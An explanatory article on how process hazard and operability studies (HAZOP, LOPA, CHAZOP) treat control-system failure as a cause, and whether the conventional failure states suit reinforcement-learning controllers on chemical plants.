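# How process HAZOP treats control system failure as a cause, and whether learned controllers fit

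## Control loops, learned controllers and how a HAZOP works

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review of a chemical plant or a similar process. The team works through the plant's drawings section by section, asks how each section could deviate from its intended operation, and records the possible causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation. According to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, the British company ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963. Primatech, which makes HAZOP software, calls it the most commonly used method of process hazard analysis in the world.

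Failures of a plant's automatic control are among the main causes that a HAZOP identifies. For most of the method's history, these were failures of simple controllers, each attached to one valve. A few plants now run controllers whose rules were learned in training rather than designed by an engineer, and some of these move several valves together. It is an open question whether the usual HAZOP entries still describe how a learned controller can fail, and answering it requires some knowledge of both the controllers and the review.

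### One level loop

In a simple example, liquid enters a vessel continuously and leaves through a pipe at the bottom, and a control loop keeps the level steady. A transmitter measures the level and sends the reading as an electric current, by convention 4 milliamps for empty and 20 for full. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the level the operator has asked for, and calculates an output between 0 and 100%. This output sets how far the valve on the outlet pipe opens. When the level rises above the setpoint, the controller opens the valve further, more liquid leaves, and the level comes back down.

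The current starts at 4 milliamps rather than zero so that a broken wire isn't mistaken for an empty vessel. A reading below the range means a fault, and the control system can raise an alarm or take a preset action. Compressed air usually moves the valve against a spring, and if the air or electrical supply fails, the spring pushes the valve fully open or fully shut. On this outlet, a valve that springs shut lets the vessel fill, while one that springs open drains it and may let gas into equipment built for liquid. Neither is harmless, so the designer chooses the position that the rest of the plant can better withstand.

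The rule inside the controller is nearly always PID, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, write it, for a controller that acts at regular time steps, in this form:

$$u_t = K_p e_t + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\sum_{k=0}^{t} e_k + K_p\tau_d\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Here $u_t$ is the output, $e_t$ is the setpoint minus the measurement, and $K_p$, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$ are constants that an engineer tunes. Suppose the setpoint is 50% and the level is 55%, so $e_t$ is −5. With $K_p$ at −2 (negative because an outlet valve has to open when the level is high), the first term adds 10 percentage points to the valve opening. The second term keeps growing as long as the error lasts, which removes any remaining offset. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. An engineer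 who knows the three constants and the recent readings can work out on paper which way the valve will move.

### Layers of protection

The loop belongs to the basic process control system (BPCS), the computers and instruments that run the plant from day to day. Engineers do not rely on it alone. If the level or pressure goes outside its normal band, an alarm sounds so that an operator can act. If that fails, a separate shutdown system, called the safety instrumented system, trips the process, for instance by cutting off the feed. If the pressure still rises too far, it forces open a relief valve, which works without a computer.

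IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. Its first edition (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003) requires designers to keep the basic process control system (BPCS) separate enough that its failure cannot compromise the shutdown system. The standard also warns about common cause failure, where one fault makes several things fail together. For example, if both systems use the same model of transmitter, a defect in that model may cause an emergency and also prevent the shutdown system from responding.

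The risk reduction credited to each layer depends on what has already failed. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) allows an alarm to cut the risk by a factor of up to ten, but only if it is independent of the BPCS and the operator has both enough time and something effective to do. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten, and accepts one in a hundred only where the site has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. Relief valves are usually credited with cutting the risk by a factor of 100 or more. The HSE counts control system failure as part of how the accident begins, so the control system gets no credit for protecting against an accident that it started.

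### What a controller writes to

The PID controller on the vessel takes one measurement and sends one number to one valve. Engineers also link PID controllers in cascade control, where the level controller's output becomes the setpoint of a flow controller, which moves the valve.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the process to control many variables together. At each step, it predicts how several measurements would respond to possible moves, picks the moves that best meet the targets within the plant's limits, carries out the first and repeats the calculation. According to Bloor and colleagues, MPC usually sits above the PID loops and gives them setpoints, although engineers sometimes let it move a valve directly.

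Reinforcement learning instead trains a function, called a policy, to act as the controller. The policy, written $u = \pi_\theta(x)$, turns measurements $x$ into outputs $u$. It is usually a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, of which there may be many thousands. During training, the network runs a process repeatedly and receives a score at each step, and an algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to raise the total score. For safety, this normally happens on a simulator, so how well the controller works on the plant depends on how closely the simulator matches it. Once trained, the network computes its outputs in a single quick calculation. It has no equivalent of $K_p$ that an engineer could check to see which way a valve will move.

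A learned controller can sit at any level of this hierarchy, and where it sits matters a good deal for safety. Some write straight to valves. In the heating and cooling system of *From Data to Valves* (2026), a learned policy takes in 21 values for each unit every five minutes and puts out a valve position from 0 to 100%. A chemical plant has done something similar: the learned controller in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) took over two valves that operators had been adjusting by hand. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents run the removal of acid gas. Yokogawa (2025), which supplied them, describes this as direct control but does not specify whether the agents write valve positions or setpoints. (Their algorithm, as its name indicates, relies on kernel functions, another kind of trainable formula,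 so "learned" and "neural" are not quite the same thing.)

Other designs leave the PID loops in place. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes learned control laws that replace the MPC and send their outputs to the PID layer. Learning can also be used to tune the PID controllers. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a neural policy chooses an operating recipe and the constants of the PID controllers that carry it out. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026), a learning agent finds the parameters, but an ordinary PID controller does the controlling. Designs that support PID in ways like these are common, judging by *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025).

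If a learned controller writes setpoints, a PID loop still sits between it and the valve, and engineers can limit the range of setpoints the loop will accept. This gives some protection, but a PID loop will hold a bad setpoint as steadily as a good one. If the learned controller writes directly to the valves, the only things between them are any fixed limits engineers have placed on its outputs.

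### The review, step by step

A HAZOP team has three to eight members, according to Primatech. One leads, and the others know the plant's design, operation, maintenance or controls. They divide the plant into nodes, mostly vessels and lengths of pipe, and state the design intent for each node, meaning what should happen there. Then they combine a parameter such as flow, level or pressure with each of seven guidewords: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than. Each combination that makes sense is a deviation. For example, "reverse flow" means backflow, while "no temperature" is meaningless.

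For the vessel above, combining "more" with "level" gives a high level. The team lists possible causes: the level loop fails, someone shuts a hand valve downstream, or the outlet pipe blocks. It takes these one at a time and commonly leaves out pairs of independent causes, which practitioners call double jeopardy.

For each cause the team works out the consequence as if every safeguard had failed. This looks pessimistic, and it has a purpose. A team that assumed the relief valve would work would write down "relief valve opens", rate the event as minor, and never ask whether one relief valve was enough. Only after settling the worst credible outcome does the team list the safeguards, decide whether they suffice, and give somebody an action if they do not. A row of the worksheet might look like this:

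| Deviation | Cause | Consequence with no safeguards | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More level | Level control loop fails and the outlet valve closes | Vessel fills with liquid, pressure exceeds design, vessel ruptures, fire, possible death | High-pressure trip; relief valve | Process engineer to confirm that the relief valve can pass the full liquid flow |

The cause column usually contains very little detail about the controller. When Haugen and Rausand list for their students what can cause too much flow, they name increased pumping capacity, leaking exchanger tubes and several other mechanical causes, but for the controller they write only "control faults". With one PID controller on one valve, a team can work out the specific faults itself.

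Dividing the process into nodes creates a separate difficulty, because the team examines the nodes one at a time, while a controller that adjusts the feed, the steam and the outlet together has valves in three of them. Primatech accounts for events that cross node boundaries, such as floods and the loss of electric power, by adding a global node that represents the whole process or some aspect of it. A team could also put a multivariable controller there, but someone on the team has to think of it.

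### From the worksheet to a number

The worksheet lists what could happen, and many companies then estimate how often it would happen. They usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of one cause by the probability that each independent safeguard fails.

Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a vessel much like the one above. If it overfills it will rupture, and the flammable liquid that escapes will catch fire. The level loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. Its high-level alarm earns no credit, because the alarm comes from the loop that has just failed. A pressure control loop could vent the vessel, but it runs in the same BPCS and earns none either. The relief valve fails one time in a hundred, and someone is near the vessel a tenth of the time. So the frequency of a death from this cause is

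$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0001 \text{ per year,}$$

or once in 10,000 years. The company's target is once in a million. An operator's error during start-up adds another 0.00002 a year, and closing the gap then takes a high-pressure trip that fails no more than about 8 times in 1,000 demands.

Every result in that calculation scales with the first number, which is a convention. Beedle attributes 0.1 per year to IEC 61511, but the standard's wording is a little different. Under clause 8.2.2 of the 2003 edition, the dangerous failure rate of an ordinary BPCS "shall not be assumed to be better than" 10⁻⁵ per hour. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a long-standing contributor to the American committee on the subject, reads out the 2016 wording in a podcast. It keeps the same limit but now refers to the average frequency of dangerous failures of a BPCS "as an initiating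 source". A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is 0.088 failures a year, or one in a little over 11 years. Companies round this to one every ten years.

The clause therefore caps the reliability that an analyst may assume. It does not measure how often loops fail, and both men think the real failure rate is usually lower. Beedle points out that a site with 200 loops, each with 0.1 dangerous failures a year, would see one every couple of weeks, which does not match what plant staff tell him. He also says that many failures are slow drifts, which operators catch in time. Marszal agrees that the figure is pessimistic but defends it, because anyone who claims a better rate is in effect claiming that the loop meets the lowest grade of safety equipment, and should then have to design and test it to that grade. People also retune ordinary loops, or leave them in manual, without formal review.

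That defence is reasonable for a PID loop but applies less easily to a learned controller. The HSE expects a company to support its failure rate with operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or data from industry databases. A newly trained network has no operating experience, and databases on transmitters, valves and computer cards cover only the hardware around it. The HSE also says in its guidance that any use of a "learning system for direct process control" should count as novel and needs its own assessment of the risks. Even if such a controller did fail about 0.1 times per year, that rate would not describe what the valves do during a failure.

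This worry predates neural control. Brazendale (1995) warned that computer-based systems have failure modes that are complex, very numerous and not always predictable, and gave the example of a computer opening a valve at the wrong time. HAZOP teams have mostly handled this by recording a few simple states of the loop (fails high, fails low, frozen) or by assuming that the controller may send any output its valves allow. For the level loop, either convention lets the team identify the closed outlet valve and the overfilled vessel. But a neural network that reads twenty measurements and moves the feed, the steam and the outlet together can go wrong while every transmitter, wire and valve works, and it is then unclear what the team should write in the cause column.

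## The view that the three failure states are enough

The simplest approach is to give a learned controller the same three failure states as any other loop: fails high, fails low or frozen. On this view, a controller can affect the plant in only a few ways, whatever is inside it, and a HAZOP needs to consider those effects but not the reasons for them. The any-output assumption is a stronger version of the same view. Both have a better case than their crude wording suggests.

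### Where the three states came from

The origin of HAZOP itself is fairly clear. ICI's engineers adapted it from method study, a technique for questioning how people do a job. Lihou, in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, traces HAZOP to a 1968 paper by Elliott and Owen of ICI. They asked what, how, when, where and why about a process design, and suggested near the end of the paper that hazard surveys could use the same approach. Lawley's paper followed in 1974 and an industry guide in 1977. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, count Trevor Kletz among the ICI engineers present at its beginning.

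The origin of the three states is much less clear. The history above covers the questions and guidewords, but not who first wrote "controller fails high" in a cause column or when the practice became standard. The most likely sources are the hardware of the time and studies of how it failed, but this is a guess based on resemblance.

Valves are one possible source of this view. A valve with a spring fails open or closed, and one without a spring may stay where it was. Engineers often mark these positions on the drawings, so a HAZOP team can see "open", "closed" and "in place" before discussion begins. The third position has had less attention. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), guidance from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers valves that fail open or closed but excludes those that hold their last position, along with internal failures of instruments.

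Instrument signals suggest the same list. In *Malfunction of Process Instruments and Its Detection Using a Process Control Computer*, Anyakora (1971) collected repair records for about 9,500 instruments at three chemical works, covering some 4,500 instrument-years. He wanted a computer to recognise a faulty instrument from its signal, so he sketched how faulty readings look on a chart recorder: stuck at zero, stuck at full scale, unchanging, too noisy, cycling or drifting. The first three are low, high and frozen. From the operators' comments on the repair tickets, he judged that most failures were "hard-over", meaning that the signal goes to zero or full scale.

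This supports the convention only weakly. Anyakora gave no count, and he inferred the signals from remarks as brief as "not working properly". He also treated an instrument as failed when the operator was dissatisfied with it, which favours failures that people notice. A reading that had drifted by a few per cent might never have produced a ticket. The tickets also include valves that hunted, swinging back and forth without settling, and one that "seemed to have reversed its action". So the three states are a selection from a longer list that engineers already had in 1971.

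His failure rates help explain why teams had little reason to look inside the controller. A liquid level measurement had 1.70 faults a year, a control valve 0.60 and a controller 0.29. In a loop with one of each, the controller would account for about 11% of the faults. (These rates include minor faults, so they are not comparable with the 0.1 dangerous failures a year that analysts use in LOPA.) Later figures are similar. ARIA (2014), the French database of industrial accidents, cites records from ten international oil groups between 1981 and 2009 in which actuators caused 50% of control and safety malfunctions, sensors 42% and processing 8%. The processing figure is based on only ten models of control logic unit.

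Frank Lees, who had supervised Anyakora's thesis, later wrote *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*. It describes the most obvious results of instrument failure as a trip that fails to work and "a control loop moving in the dangerous direction". The second phrase is close to the thinking behind the convention, which is that the team needs to know which way the loop moved before it needs to know why.

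### A debutaniser, and what "high" means

Feltoe (2008), in *Adding Failure Effects to HAZOP*, defends the practice. Feltoe is a consultant in New Zealand who had applied his version of it in about 100 studies. His worked example is a debutaniser, a distillation column that removes butane from condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon. A flow controller, FC-1, sets the feed. Hot oil heats the bottom of the column through a heat exchanger called the reboiler, butane leaves at the top, and a level controller, LC-1, lets the remaining liquid out to storage. A temperature controller, TC-1, keeps the column hot enough to drive off the butane, because condensate with too much butane evaporates too easily to meet the transport specification.

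Before using the guidewords, Feltoe has the team go along the line and list each loop twice, once failing high and once failing low. His first entry is "FC-1 Fails Hi", which reduces throughput, a consequence he calls not significant. The second is "FC-1 Fails Lo", which lets in too much feed. The column may flood, and the product goes off specification and is expensive to reprocess. Feltoe rates this risk as high and asks for two temperature alarms.

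Some readers will expect these the other way round. Feltoe uses "high" for the measurement. The flow transmitter reads more than the true flow, the controller closes the valve to bring the reading down, and the real flow drops. Someone who takes "high" to mean the controller's output will picture the valve opening, and will then read on the worksheet that this is harmless. Here are three of his entries under both meanings, assuming valves that open as the output rises:

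| Entry | The measurement reads high (Feltoe's meaning) | The controller's output goes high |
|---|---|---|
| FC-1 fails high | Feed valve closes and throughput falls. Low risk | Feed valve opens and the column may flood. High risk |
| LC-1 fails high | Outlet valve opens, the level falls, the reboiler tubes are exposed and vapour reaches storage. High risk | The same |
| TC-1 fails high | Heating falls and butane stays in the product. Medium risk | Heating rises and the bottom of the column gets too hot |

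The level loop gives the same result under either meaning, so a reader could check LC-1, find that it makes sense, and still get the other two backwards. This is because a level controller on an outlet opens its valve when the measurement rises, while a flow controller closes it. The LC-1 row also contains a third usage in one of its safeguards, "Vent sized for LCV fail open", where the level control valve (LCV) is what fails.

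With one measurement and one valve, an explanatory sentence at the top of the worksheet fixes this. It would not be enough for a neural controller that reads twenty measurements and moves three valves. "Fails high" would not identify a measurement or a valve, and the team could not translate one into the other because the controller has no fixed direction of action. The team would have to name the valve in the row and write "open" or "closed".

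Feltoe's list has no entry for a frozen loop, so his version of the convention has two states. He could defend the omission by arguing that a frozen output has no effect until the feed or another condition changes, and then leaves the valve too far open or too far shut. For a single valve, those are milder forms of the two failures already on the list.

### Listing effects and leaving the modes for later

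Feltoe's method works with failure effects and leaves failure modes for later. The effect is what the fault does to the loop, such as a level reading that is too high, and the mode is how the fault came about. One effect may have many modes. The impulse line, a small tube that connects a transmitter to the process, can block, leak or freeze. At the largest works in Anyakora's survey, 194 of 364 impulse line failures were blockages and 99 were leaks. A team that analysed each mode separately for every transmitter would fill pages with rows that had the same few consequences.

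Feltoe has the team list any credible effect and work out where it leads. If the consequence is serious and the failure likely enough, someone analyses the failure's modes afterwards, as an action from the HAZOP. He treats an unlikely failure as still credible, so it stays on the list, though its low likelihood may later be a reason to accept the risk.

The alternative is a full failure modes analysis. Pasman and Rogers say that this method emerged at about the same time as HAZOP but starts from the components and how they fail, whereas HAZOP starts from deviations in the process. *Formalisation of failure mode analysis for control systems* describes a thorough form, in which the analyst traces the sequence of events after each failure or group of failures. The paper's reasons for the extra work are that complex control systems can fail in many ways, with many different recovery actions and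 consequences, and that the tracing can identify improbable but serious failures. Feltoe in effect uses the list of components but skips most of the tracing.

Feltoe's main reason for starting with equipment failures is fatigue. A large study can take weeks, and he writes that by the 57th appearance of "High Flow" a team is liable to "analysis paralysis". Some members also find the guidewords abstract, and it is easier to ask them how each piece of equipment might fail. Their answers cover most of what the guidewords would have found, and the team then applies the guidewords to catch the rest. Feltoe took the idea from batch processes, where he had teams assume, at each stage, that each item was in the wrong state.

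He says a conscientious team using only the guidewords should find the same problems. He believes the list reduces omissions, but describes this as a subjective view that clients support. He also concedes that a ready-made list can inhibit lateral thinking, but doubts that much of it happens after a few days of HAZOP anyway. That is probably true when the team has already reviewed dozens of flow loops. But for a type of controller that nobody in the room has seen before, lateral thinking may be the only way to find a new kind of failure.

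Feltoe also leaves control valves off the list. He argues that a transmitter fault is the worst case for the loop, because the operator will not know it has happened, so treating the valve separately is "unnecessary repetition". For example, if a level loop has a setpoint of 50% and its transmitter starts to read 10 points high, the controller holds the reading at 50% while the true level settles at 40%. The operator sees a loop exactly on its setpoint. As the error grows, the true level falls, and at an error of 50 points the vessel is empty while the screen still shows 50%. If the valve had stuck open instead, the vessel would also have emptied, but the transmitter would have shown the level falling.

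LANL gives an example that is, if anything, worse. When a transmitter on a heated process loses its signal, the controller reads the loss as a low temperature and adds heat. The high-temperature alarm uses the same signal, so it does not sound. An extra alarm for a lost signal would detect a sudden loss but not a gradual one.

The argument is strongest for faults that develop slowly. A level transmitter that jumps to full scale shows 100% on the screen, and Anyakora thought these hard-over failures were the most common. If actuators cause half of all malfunctions, as in ARIA's figures, a list of transmitter faults may contain every consequence and still leave out the more common cause. This matters when someone has to estimate a frequency for the row.

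A more basic difficulty with learned controllers is that, to get from a wrong reading to a valve position, the team assumes the controller will respond correctly to the wrong number. This is safe for PID, where the direction of the response is known, but a network may respond badly even to accurate readings. Feltoe's rules have no obvious place for this. One of the "truths" about HAZOP in his paper is that the team takes the design as correct, so a wrongly sized valve, for example, is not a failure for the team to raise. By this standard, a network that has learned a poor rule is a design error, and it would be left out of the review unless the team had some other reason to ask what happens when the valve goes the wrong way.

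### Any output the valve allows

The reason is the any-output assumption, under which the team treats the controller as able to send any value from 0 to 100%, at any time and for any cause, including bad design. The valve can still only be somewhere between shut and fully open. If the relief valves and trips keep the plant safe over that whole range, it doesn't matter what happens inside the controller.

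Feltoe already relies on this in the LC-1 row. If the level valve opens fully, the liquid drains out and vapour follows it to storage, at a rate that depends on the pressures and the valve's size. An engineer who sizes the storage vent for that rate does not need to know whether a transmitter, a controller or a person opened the valve. Lihou considers a high-pressure separator whose level valve sticks and lets gas through to equipment built for a lower pressure, and his remedies also don't depend on why the valve stuck. If the designers can't avoid the arrangement, he says, they must either rate everything downstream for the upstream pressure or fit a high-integrity trip.

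For one valve on one vessel, it is possible to prove the point. Let $A$ be the cross-section of the vessel, $h$ the level, $F_{in}$ a steady feed, and $F_{out}$ the flow through the outlet valve, whose position $v(t)$ can vary between 0 (shut) and 1 (open) in any pattern at all. Then

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = F_{in} - F_{out}(v(t)).$$

As long as nothing flows back in through the outlet, $F_{out}$ is never less than zero, and so

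$$h(t) \le h(0) + \frac{F_{in}\,t}{A}.$$

The right-hand side is the level with the outlet shut. No sequence of outputs, however strange, can fill the vessel faster than a closed valve does. Suppose the feed is 20 cubic metres an hour and the high-level trip acts when 2 cubic metres of space remain. The trip then has at least six minutes to stop the feed, whatever the controller did beforehand and whatever it does next. A network with a million adjustable numbers can't shorten those six minutes, and neither can a badly tuned PID loop. (If the controller also sets the feed, the calculation has to use the largest feed that the feed valve can pass.)

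This fits the way engineers usually divide the work between control and protection. In *Automatic Control and Instrumentation for Hazardous Processes*, Isaac warned that automatic control may introduce its own special hazards, and recommended automatic shutdown where it is essential. Rushton (1992) describes it as conventional to count control system failure, as the HSE does, among the events protective devices must handle. Lees thought trips had been the control system's main contribution to loss prevention in recent years. He did not think operators were reliable enough in an emergency for safety to depend on them.

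*Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes an incident that illustrates this division. A reactor's chilled water came through a valve that needed air pressure to close, so it should have failed open. When the reactor began to heat up, the signal on the control screen indicated that the valve was fully open, yet the temperature kept rising and a second alarm warned of low cooling flow. In seven minutes the operator did not find the cause or open the emergency bypass. The emergency shutdown system then dumped the reactor's contents into a containment pit, which released material to the environment but injured nobody. The shutdown worked even though no one had yet understood what was wrong with the valve. A team that had assumed the valve could be in any position, whatever its spring was meant to do, would have had this case on its worksheet.

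### What this offers a team with a neural controller

The most obvious advantage of assuming that the controller could produce any output is that the HAZOP team doesn't have to explain the network. LANL tells designers to acknowledge that the failure mode of some digital controllers is "unpredictable", and a neural network is a stronger case of the same problem, so the assumption is sensible. The team doesn't have to predict the failure or settle whether a bad output came from a broken transmitter, a gap in the training data or a mistake in the score that the network learned from.

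The number of cases to review is also finite. A controller with three valves gives six rows if the team considers one valve at a time, and eight combinations if all three move at once, each to either end of its travel. With ten valves the figures are 20 and 1,024, and no team would review 1,024 combinations.

A relief valve that can pass the full flow works equally well whichever version of the network is running. If the company retrains the controller, the consequences on the worksheet still hold, provided that the valves, their limits and the protection have not changed. An analysis of the network's behaviour would have to be redone. The frequencies may not hold either, because assuming that the controller can produce any output does not show how often a new network will send a control valve to the wrong position.

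Covering the whole range can be expensive, because it may require a thicker vessel, a larger vent or another trip. Lihou notes that when a HAZOP of the detailed drawings exposes a fault in the basic concept, economics often limit what can be done. A company that adds a learned controller to an existing plant is in that position from the start. It loses nothing if the existing relief and trips already cover full valve travel, but if the designers relied, without saying so, on the old controller working properly, somebody has to find out where.

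Feltoe's worksheet suggests that such places are common. He fills in the consequences and safeguards for five control loop failures on the debutaniser. Two of them, both on the level loop, have an independent level switch. The other three, including the flooded column that he rates as high risk, depend on an operator noticing something or on a laboratory test of the product. For these three, the team can use the valve's range to work out how severe the consequences could be, but no hardware is in place to prevent them.

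### The premises

Kletz, who was there when ICI developed HAZOP, came to think that a team has to ask what the computer will do. Whether a team can avoid that question by assuming any output depends on six conditions:

1. The worst outcome lies at one end of the valve's travel. In the vessel above it does. If a half-open valve is worse than an open or a shut one, or if the worst case is some mixture of positions on several valves, then two rows per valve will miss it.
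2. Order and timing add nothing. Feltoe himself has a counterexample, from emergency shutdown valves: if the outlet closes before the inlet, the pressure rises, even though both valves end up where they should be. Valves that keep swinging back and forth raise a similar doubt.
3. One failure moves one valve while the rest of the plant runs normally. A controller with several outputs can move several valves through a single cause.
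4. The range on the worksheet is the range on the plant. Feltoe warns that when maintenance staff change a control valve's trim, the internal parts that govern how much it passes, they can undermine the sizing of the relief valve downstream. Limits in software belong in the calculation only if something other than the controller enforces them.
5. The relief valves and trips cover the full range and share nothing with the controller that could disable them, such as a transmitter or a computer.
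6. Where the safeguard is a person, that person notices in time. Feltoe credits operators with watching the column's temperatures, and next to the laboratory test for the flooded column he writes "too late".

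## The view that the team must ask what the computer will do

Trevor Kletz edited a safety newsletter for ICI's engineers. Issue 152, from October 1981, is now available from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) as *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. Its first item, on the hazards of microprocessors, covers software errors and faulty hardware, such as a microprocessor at an ICI plant that opened every valve after a power failure. But Kletz suspects that the most serious hazards arise without either fault, when the computer does exactly what it was programmed to do and nobody has worked out what that will be.

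### A false oil alarm

His example comes from another company, where a computer ran a batch reactor, a vessel that makes its product one load at a time. Cooling water removed the heat of the reaction through a reflux condenser, which turns vapour from the boiling liquid back into liquid and returns it to the reactor. If anything went wrong on the plant, the computer's one rule was to leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm.

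In one incident, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer was starting to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and left the controls where they were, so the cooling water stayed at a low flow. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal and the signal false. By then the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had lifted, and the contents had discharged to the atmosphere.

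Apart from the false signal, no equipment had failed. The company had carried out a HAZOP-type study, but Kletz says the people involved did not understand what went on inside the computer.

Brazendale and Lloyd retell the story in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems* and add that the programmers were unsure what keeping the variables "as they were" meant. The phrase could refer to the reactor's temperature or to the cooling flow. Control engineers usually call the quantity that a loop regulates, here the temperature, the controlled variable. To keep the temperature as it was, the computer would have had to go on increasing the cooling, but it held the cooling flow constant instead.

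### Why "frozen" would not have been enough

Suppose the team had written "cooling water control frozen" in the cause column. To work out the consequence, they would have needed to know when it froze. While the reaction gives off more heat than the condenser can remove, the temperature $T$ rises according to

$$Mc\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q_r(t) - Q_c$$

where $M$ is the mass in the reactor, $c$ its specific heat, $Q_r$ the heat from the reaction, and $Q_c$ the heat that the condenser can remove at the frozen water flow. Take 10 tonnes of liquid that needs 20,000 kJ to warm by one degree (the figures are invented). If the reaction gives off 1,000 kW and the cooling has frozen at a flow that removes only 200 kW, the reactor gains a degree every 25 seconds. After 20 minutes at the gearbox, the operators would come back to a reactor 48 degrees hotter, or worse, since most reactions speed up as they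 warm.

If the same false signal had arrived late in the batch, with the cooling at 1,000 kW and the reaction down to 300 kW, the computer would have responded in the same way. The held flow would have been more than enough, and the operators would have had only a nuisance alarm.

A team can deal with this by asking about "frozen" separately for each phase. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, says that every step of a batch needs its own analysis with its own guidewords, but that teams in the 1980s tended to treat batch plants like continuous ones and so missed possible outcomes. Applying the any-output assumption to each phase would also have revealed the danger, because a team that imagined the cooling valve shut just after the catalyst went in would have realized that the reactor would overheat.

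It would probably not have seen how easily this could happen. Any fault signal, from anywhere on the plant, would freeze the cooling. With 50 such signals, each giving a false alarm once in five years, and a reactor that is vulnerable for 5% of the time, the frequency is

$$50 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.5 \text{ per year.}$$

That is five times the 0.1 that an analyst would normally assume for the cooling loop in LOPA. These figures are also invented, but when a rule applies to every fault, the fault frequencies always add up in this way. The team would probably also have put the oil signal and the loss of cooling in separate rows, and dismissed the two happening together as double jeopardy. Only someone who knew the rule could have seen that the program made them a single event.

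### Two meanings of "black box"

Kletz blames the accident on treating the computer as a black box, which he defines as "something that will do what we want it to do" without anyone needing to understand the inside. This is easy to confuse with the any-output assumption, which also doesn't require the team to understand the inside. But a team that assumes any output is possible provides protection against the worst the controller could do, whereas the team Kletz criticises expected the controller to behave sensibly and so did not investigate further.

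In practice, one team can do both without noticing. In the row where the temperature controller is the cause, the team assumes the valve may move to any position. In the next row, the feed arrives too warm, and the team writes that the controller will increase the cooling. This entry relies on the controller working properly, which is usually reasonable for a PID loop but would have been wrong for the reactor whenever another fault signal was present. To apply the any-output assumption consistently, the team could not rely on the controller in any row.

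Kletz's alternative is for the team to "query precisely what the computer will do" for every deviation. The deviations he lists are backflow, more and less flow, more and less temperature, more pressure, loss of power, and loss of an input or output signal. The team then works out the consequences. If these are hazardous, or would stop the plant running efficiently, it considers different instructions for the computer and independent back-up systems.

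An ordinary worksheet lists a control fault as a possible cause of high temperature. Kletz also asks what the controller will do in response to the high temperature, or to a low oil signal. He objects to blanket instructions of the form "when a fault develops, do this", whether people or computers have to follow them, and wants each fault considered separately in each operating mode. That is a lot of work, since 50 fault signals and six phases require 300 answers.

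There is little evidence on whether the effort is worthwhile. Brazendale reports an HSE analysis of 34 incidents, which suggests that most control failures probably originated in poor specifications, though he warns that the sample is too small for statistical conclusions. Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, gives an earlier HSE breakdown, probably of an overlapping set of incidents. Just over 10% of the causes were poor functional specifications, where the evidence suggested that nobody had recognised the hazards. More than 30% were poor safety integrity, such as missing back-up or safety devices. The first group supports Kletz, but the larger second group supports those who would rather spend the time on protection that works whatever the computer does.

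### From Kletz's question to CHAZOP

Engineers turned this kind of questioning into a separate review, the computer or control system HAZOP, usually shortened to CHAZOP. By 1988, ICI was using a checklist under that name, with questions drawn from its own incident records. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a 1989 proposal by Pitblado and colleagues for three tiers: a conventional HAZOP, then one for the computer systems, then one for human factors. In 1991, the HSE published a contract research report by Andow, *Guidance on HAZOP procedures for computer-controlled plants*. Other schemes followed, and *Computer Control and Human Error*, a 1995 book by Kletz and others, includes an overview of them.

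General HAZOP guidance was slower to cover computer control. According to Crawley, IChemE published its guide to best practice for HAZOP in 2000 and added a chapter on computer-controlled processes only in the second edition, in 2008. In the third edition this chapter, *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, describes two levels of examination, an enhanced HAZOP study and a full examination of the computer system (CHAZOP). Similarly, the NSW guidelines let the team examine the computer as a distinct part of the general HAZOP or, if the system is complex enough, in a separate study.

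The guidelines justify the extra work on the grounds that a single fault in a computer system can disable several control loops at once. The loops may share one input/output card, the circuit board that connects the computer to its instruments and valves. The remedies are to use two independent systems or to wire the most important circuits directly. Under the guidelines, the HAZOP of the whole plant is not complete until someone has reviewed these systems.

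At Seqwater, a water utility in Queensland, the review is now compulsory for process systems. Seqwater's *Engineering Technical Hazard Study* (2025) places it after the main HAZOP. Its nodes are functional areas of the control system instead of pipes and vessels, and the team consists mainly of control, instrument and electrical engineers, with some members from the HAZOP team for continuity. Other organisations work from simpler lists of prompts, such as Hydro Tasmania's *What If Study (Controls HazOpS) Prompt Library* (2015). Typical questions, drawn from these two documents, the NSW guidelines and an HSE checklist that Brazendale and Lloyd reproduce, include the following:

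| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Signals | What if an input is lost, frozen, distorted or out of range? What if one card fails and takes several channels with it? |
| Power | What must the controller do when power fails, and when it returns? What if it reboots without warning? |
| Timing | Does the controller read its inputs often enough? What if a sequence fails to start, stops partway or runs in the wrong order? |
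| Modes | Do the requirements differ between start-up, normal operation and shutdown? |
| Programmed responses | What will the software do with a value outside the expected range, or with an unexpected command? What if the logic is wrong? |

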